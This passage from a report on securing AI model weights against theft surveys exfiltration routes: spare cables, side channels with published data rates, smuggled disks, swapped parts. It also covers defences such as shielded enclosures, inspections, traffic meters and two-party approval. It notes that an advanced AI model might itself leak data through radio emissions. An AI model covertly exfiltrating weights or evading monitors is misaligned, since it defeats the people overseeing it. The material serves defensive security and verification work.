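Besides the slow link, the enclave may have ways out that the developer did not intend. If a forgotten cable runs at a gigabit per second, a thief can send a 2 TB model, compressed 16-fold, through it in 17 minutes.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 security experts, lists three kinds of route for stolen weights: a data centre's main networks, its management networks and covert channels. Past incidents give little basis for ranking them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by December 2025, although some models had leaked.

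### Cables and building systems

Servers usually connect to a second network, with its own cables and switches, which administrators use to restart or repair machines whose main software has failed. This management network has to stay entirely inside the enclave or send its outbound traffic through the capped link.

Builders also tend to lay more optical fibre than they need at first, because adding it later is expensive. Once somebody attaches equipment to both ends of a spare fibre, it can carry far more data than the slow link. Removing the spare fibres is safest.

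Cooling, power and fire-alarm systems have their own computers, and outside contractors often monitor them remotely. Some of their signals have to get out. A mechanical relay that switches a few times per second could report a fire but would need thousands of years to leak a terabyte. Thiergart and colleagues' open questions include the isolation of power, cooling and fire suppression shared between protected areas.

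The draft SL5 standard is stricter about radio. It bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the protected area, and staff must physically remove or disable any wireless hardware inside other equipment. The walls must block radio signals, and dedicated power equipment must prevent anyone from reading data off the electricity supply.

### Signals that nobody designed

Software can send data by varying the radio waves and sound a computer gives off, or by making small changes in its power use. MIRI's 2026 study of side channels (unintended physical routes for information) collected published tests of how fast such signals can carry data. At those speeds, sending a terabyte would take from a few days to thousands of years.

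| Channel | Rate in a published test | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |
| Changes in a processor's power use | 1 kilobit per second | 250 years |
| Magnetic fields from a processor, through a Faraday cage | 40 bits per second | 6,300 years |
| Ultrasound across 6 metres of air, with special transmitters | 180 kilobits per second | 17 months |
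| Vibration through 6 cm of steel, with special transmitters | 17 megabits per second | 5 days |

The first three need no added hardware inside the enclave. The steel test used devices fixed to clean, flat metal with a coupling gel, so a thief would have to install equipment on both sides of a wall. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might itself learn to send messages by varying a machine's radio emissions.

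MIRI studied these channels to help enforce future AI agreements. In its scenario, a data centre's operator has agreed to let outside inspectors monitor how it uses its AI chips. The operator owns the building and may be a state. It may hide hardware inside servers and use any channel that physics allows, but it avoids anything with a high risk of detection. Cryptographers call such an operator a covert adversary.

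The study's main finding is that defence becomes much cheaper if the inspectors can tolerate a few kilobits per second of hidden traffic. At 5 kilobits per second, sending a terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take about 51 years. A thief who compressed the weights 16-fold would still need a little over three years, longer than the two-year target in the earlier calculations.

A defender who tolerates this much leakage can ignore the slowest channels, such as magnetic fields, and weaken the others without blocking them completely. For a radio channel a billion hertz wide, Shannon's formula gives about 1 kilobit per second when the signal is 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. The defender can use metal to weaken the signal and jammers to raise the noise.

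MIRI's example design surrounds each group of eight racks with a sheet-metal enclosure. It combines several measures:

- Cables, pipes and air pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends, which block most radio and ultrasound.
- Jammers fill the enclosure with radio noise while sensors listen for signals that should not be there. The defender generates the noise and can therefore subtract it from what the sensors pick up.
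- Filters block fast signals on the power cables. Commercial filters still pass slower ones, and the 64 cables serving one enclosure could together carry 0.6 to 4.3 megabits per second. Added noise could cut this to tens of bits per second per cable.
- Cooling water falls through open air inside a transparent tank, which breaks the path for sound.
- A glass plate under each rack shatters if anyone drills up through the floor.
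- Inspectors arrive unannounced, and sometimes take equipment apart.

MIRI estimates that materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per enclosure, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks inside. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking apart ten racks could destroy $40 million of equipment. These figures come from a three-week research sprint, and MIRI expects that anyone relying on such a design would first build a prototype and have people attack it.

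An AI developer would also have to add up the leakage from all its enclosures. MIRI's limit of a few kilobits per second applies to each enclosure, and 10,000 chips at 72 per rack would fill about 18 of them. If 5 kilobits per second from each escaped the building, the total would be 90 kilobits per second, about as much as the 115,200-baud serial link carries. The building's walls therefore have to keep the combined leakage well below the cap.

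The SL5 draft sets a stricter standard for racks that process protected models. Their enclosures must weaken radio signals ten-billion-fold at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. MIRI points out that this is hard when the enclosure must also admit large amounts of air, power and optical fibre. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a reduced specification would be enough. MIRI's calculations suggest that it might be enough if the aim is only to stop the theft of terabytes.

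### How a thief differs from MIRI's operator

The operator MIRI describes loses if inspectors catch it once, whereas a thief who already has the weights has succeeded even if investigators later find the transmitter. A foreign government may not much mind being exposed. MIRI acknowledges that guarding a secret is harder because one failure is enough to lose it.

Inspections illustrate the difference. If a fraction *p* of the racks contains hidden hardware, and inspectors thoroughly check *n* racks at random, their chance of finding some is about

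1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An operator running a forbidden training project might need to alter a fifth of its racks. Inspecting ten racks would expose the project 89 percent of the time. A thief might need just one transmitter in one of the enclave's 139 racks, and the same inspection would find it about 7 percent of the time.

In other ways the thief is worse off than MIRI's operator, who chooses the staff, orders the equipment and controls the building. The thief has to get hardware past the guards or into a delivery, and then place a receiver close enough to pick up the signal.

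That advantage shrinks if outsiders share the building. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *Lawfare* that American and Chinese companies already rent space in the same data centres. An attacker there could walk in, plant a device nearby or alter hardware.

### Disks, people and a single entrance

Carrying the weights out by hand may be the fastest route. The 2 TB model takes up 125 GB when compressed 16-fold, which fits on a fingernail-sized memory card. IAPS notes that nobody can memorise or dictate files this large, so a human thief has to carry a storage device out of the building.

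In Greenblatt's proposal for Redwood Research, staff, electricity and data cables all enter the data centre through a single entrance, and thick concrete surrounds the rest. People can move freely during construction. Once training starts, nothing leaves except staff, and guards search and scan them on the way out. Inside, staff work in groups of, for example, five and watch one another.

Greenblatt listed several ways around this. Metal detectors can miss non-metallic storage, a thief could drill through a wall, and a builder could leave behind a small robot that later drills its way out with the data. Greenblatt still considered forcing thieves into such methods a big win.

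The SL5 draft relies on encrypted drives for large transfers, so it cannot adopt the rule that only people leave the enclave. Guards would have to match every outgoing drive to an approved transfer, and staff would have to destroy failed drives inside the enclave. The draft does require interlocking double doors at every entrance. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and they must escort everyone else.

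RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests exit searches, tamper protection for server racks, and compulsory holidays and job rotation for its highest levels of protection. Holidays and rotation bring in a substitute, who may notice irregularities that the usual operator has been hiding. The paper deals with research secrets, but these measures would also make it harder to smuggle out a disk.

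Another approach is to keep people out. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), a set of slides hosted by MIT, proposes minimal staff on site, restricted deliveries, fixed software and no networking. RAND's design for highly secure inference data centres includes similar restrictions, and RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would be much harder to work with in a research enclave, because researchers regularly need to run new code.

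Many developers also rent their data centres, so the landlord's staff may be able to reach the link. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which host its weights, but probably could not. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applies the same protections in its cloud environments as elsewhere.

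### Swapped parts and added cables

A physical cap can't be reconfigured remotely, but someone with access to the hardware can still defeat it by replacing the slow part with a fast one. The usual defence is a sealed housing. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) distinguish tamper-evident enclosures for AI chips, which show that someone has opened them, from tamper-responsive ones, which permanently disable the chip before the attacker can get any further.

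A seal that only shows damage may not be enough to protect a slow link. A thief who installs a gigabit transmitter can send out the compressed model in 17 minutes, and a weekly inspection will find the broken seal days later. A housing that disconnects the outbound path when opened would prevent this, but each false alarm would cause an outage.

Seals can also be forged. MIRI suggests embedding parts in clear resin full of reflective particles. Inspectors can then compare the particles' random pattern with a photograph. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* still relies mainly on guards and inspections, not on seals alone.

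Traffic meters provide a separate check. An optical splitter just outside the enclave can send part of the light to a meter without interrupting the link. nacicankaya estimates that monitoring all traffic between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to the cost of the data centre. Greenblatt proposed using several meters made by entirely different processes, so that one hidden flaw would not affect them all. The meters could be kept off the internet, with only a display for staff to read.

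Someone who checks a display once per shift would miss a 17-minute theft. If the meter cut the link after one minute above the cap, a gigabit transmitter could send 7.5 GB, or 6 percent of the compressed model, before the cutoff. The meter should also cut the link when it receives a signal it cannot decode, because a meter built for slow traffic may not decode fast traffic.

A meter on the official fibre cannot detect a second cable laid beside it, so the developer has to know every cable that crosses the boundary. This is much easier with one entrance. The SL5 draft requires hardened, alarmed conduit for all enclave traffic that leaves the protected area, even if the traffic is encrypted. The conduit makes it difficult to tap or replace the cable inside it. Only inspections of the walls and floors will reveal cables the developer doesn't know about.

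*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that both parties to an AI agreement jointly watch everything that enters or leaves a data centre. It cites the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent and says existing fences and cameras should be enough. The main aim is to stop people from removing AI chips, which are much larger than memory cards.

An attacker can also alter a component before delivery, for example by hiding a faster transmitter inside it. IAPS warns that cables, cooling equipment and power systems could arrive with such additions. X-rays and speed tests may reveal them, though a hidden part could stay inactive during a speed test.

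If two rate-limiting parts from different suppliers are connected in series, an attacker has to alter both to speed up the link. The buyer has to check the chips as well as the brand names, because two brands may use the same chip. A slow link has few parts, all of them cheap, so a developer could afford to buy several versions and take some apart.

The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on every connection between sites, but it does not extend this rule to the parts that limit an enclave's outbound speed. Its specific guidance on tamper protection covers AI accelerators but not the link. A developer that followed the draft exactly could therefore protect its chips better than the link, which is supposed to work even when all other defenses fail.

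Tamper-resistant storage for the weights would also help against stolen disks. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what the field most needs. A tamper-proof module for storing weights, which engineers still have to design and build, ranked eighth in importance.

### Harms that a working cap does not prevent

Even a cap that works perfectly lets short secrets through. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that research ideas have no natural "size defense". Participants in their workshop said that someone could give away the attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models, in a phone call or a chat at a party. A stolen idea can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, though it does not give the thief a working model.

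Encryption keys are shorter still, and a leaked key can expose the weights. If a courier carries an encrypted copy of the model to another site, an intruder could send the key over the slow link in an instant, and an accomplice who stole the drive could then decrypt the model. The keys for such drives need to stay in hardware that never outputs them, or staff need to split each key between people who must cooperate to use it.

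An intruder who uses the model in place can also collect its answers. The serial link could deliver about 470 million tokens per day if it carried nothing else. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a rival could train an imitation on a model's outputs.

The intruder might instead train a smaller imitation of the model inside the enclave and steal that. A 10 GB model would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in 22 hours. Greenblatt expected the training to be very hard to hide, because it would occupy many chips for a long time. The enclave's ban on unsigned code is another obstacle.

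Sabotage requires no outbound data. An intruder could delete the weights or insert corrupted training data over the fast inbound path. A slow link even makes it easier to block legitimate answers, because a small amount of junk traffic can fill it. Physical attacks are also possible. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026.

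### Who may change the link

A slow link will frustrate the people who depend on it. Researchers will wait for results, managers will worry about competitors, and someone will propose temporarily installing a faster cable. Agent use at one leading laboratory is doubling nearly every month, so such requests could be frequent.

Even a brief exception to the speed limit can let a thief take the whole model. In one hour, a gigabit cable can carry 450 GB, which is more than three compressed copies of the 2 TB model. If the developer instead permanently doubled the speed of a 16-kilobit link, the thief would still need a year. A developer who must allow more speed is therefore much safer with a small permanent increase than a large, brief one. An intruder who knows that congestion leads to upgrades could also fill the link with plausible traffic and wait for the developer to install a faster one.

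For the most sensitive research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend allowing no exceptions, even when systems are down. Their experts disagreed about whether measures this strict are worthwhile. Most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be burdensome, but they differed over whether a particular organisation's secrets justified the disruption.

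Published proposals do not specify who should be allowed to replace an enclave's link. The SL5 draft requires two people to approve sensitive actions but lets each developer decide which actions are sensitive. In 2025 Anthropic listed two-party authorisation, formal change management and limits on outbound traffic among its security measures, but did not say whether changes to those limits needed two approvals.

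Petrie and Aarne offer a more detailed model, a design for AI chips in which an update takes effect only if enough people or organisations from a list fixed in advance approve it. Different kinds of update can need different approvals, and the rules can also cover changes to the rules themselves.

For a slow link, this could mean letting two technicians replace a broken part with an identical one from a sealed, tested stock. A faster part would need a new calculation of the theft time and approval from the security team, senior management and perhaps an outside assessor. Research managers could request an upgrade but not approve it. The housing could have several locks, with a different department holding each key, so that nobody could skip the procedure alone.
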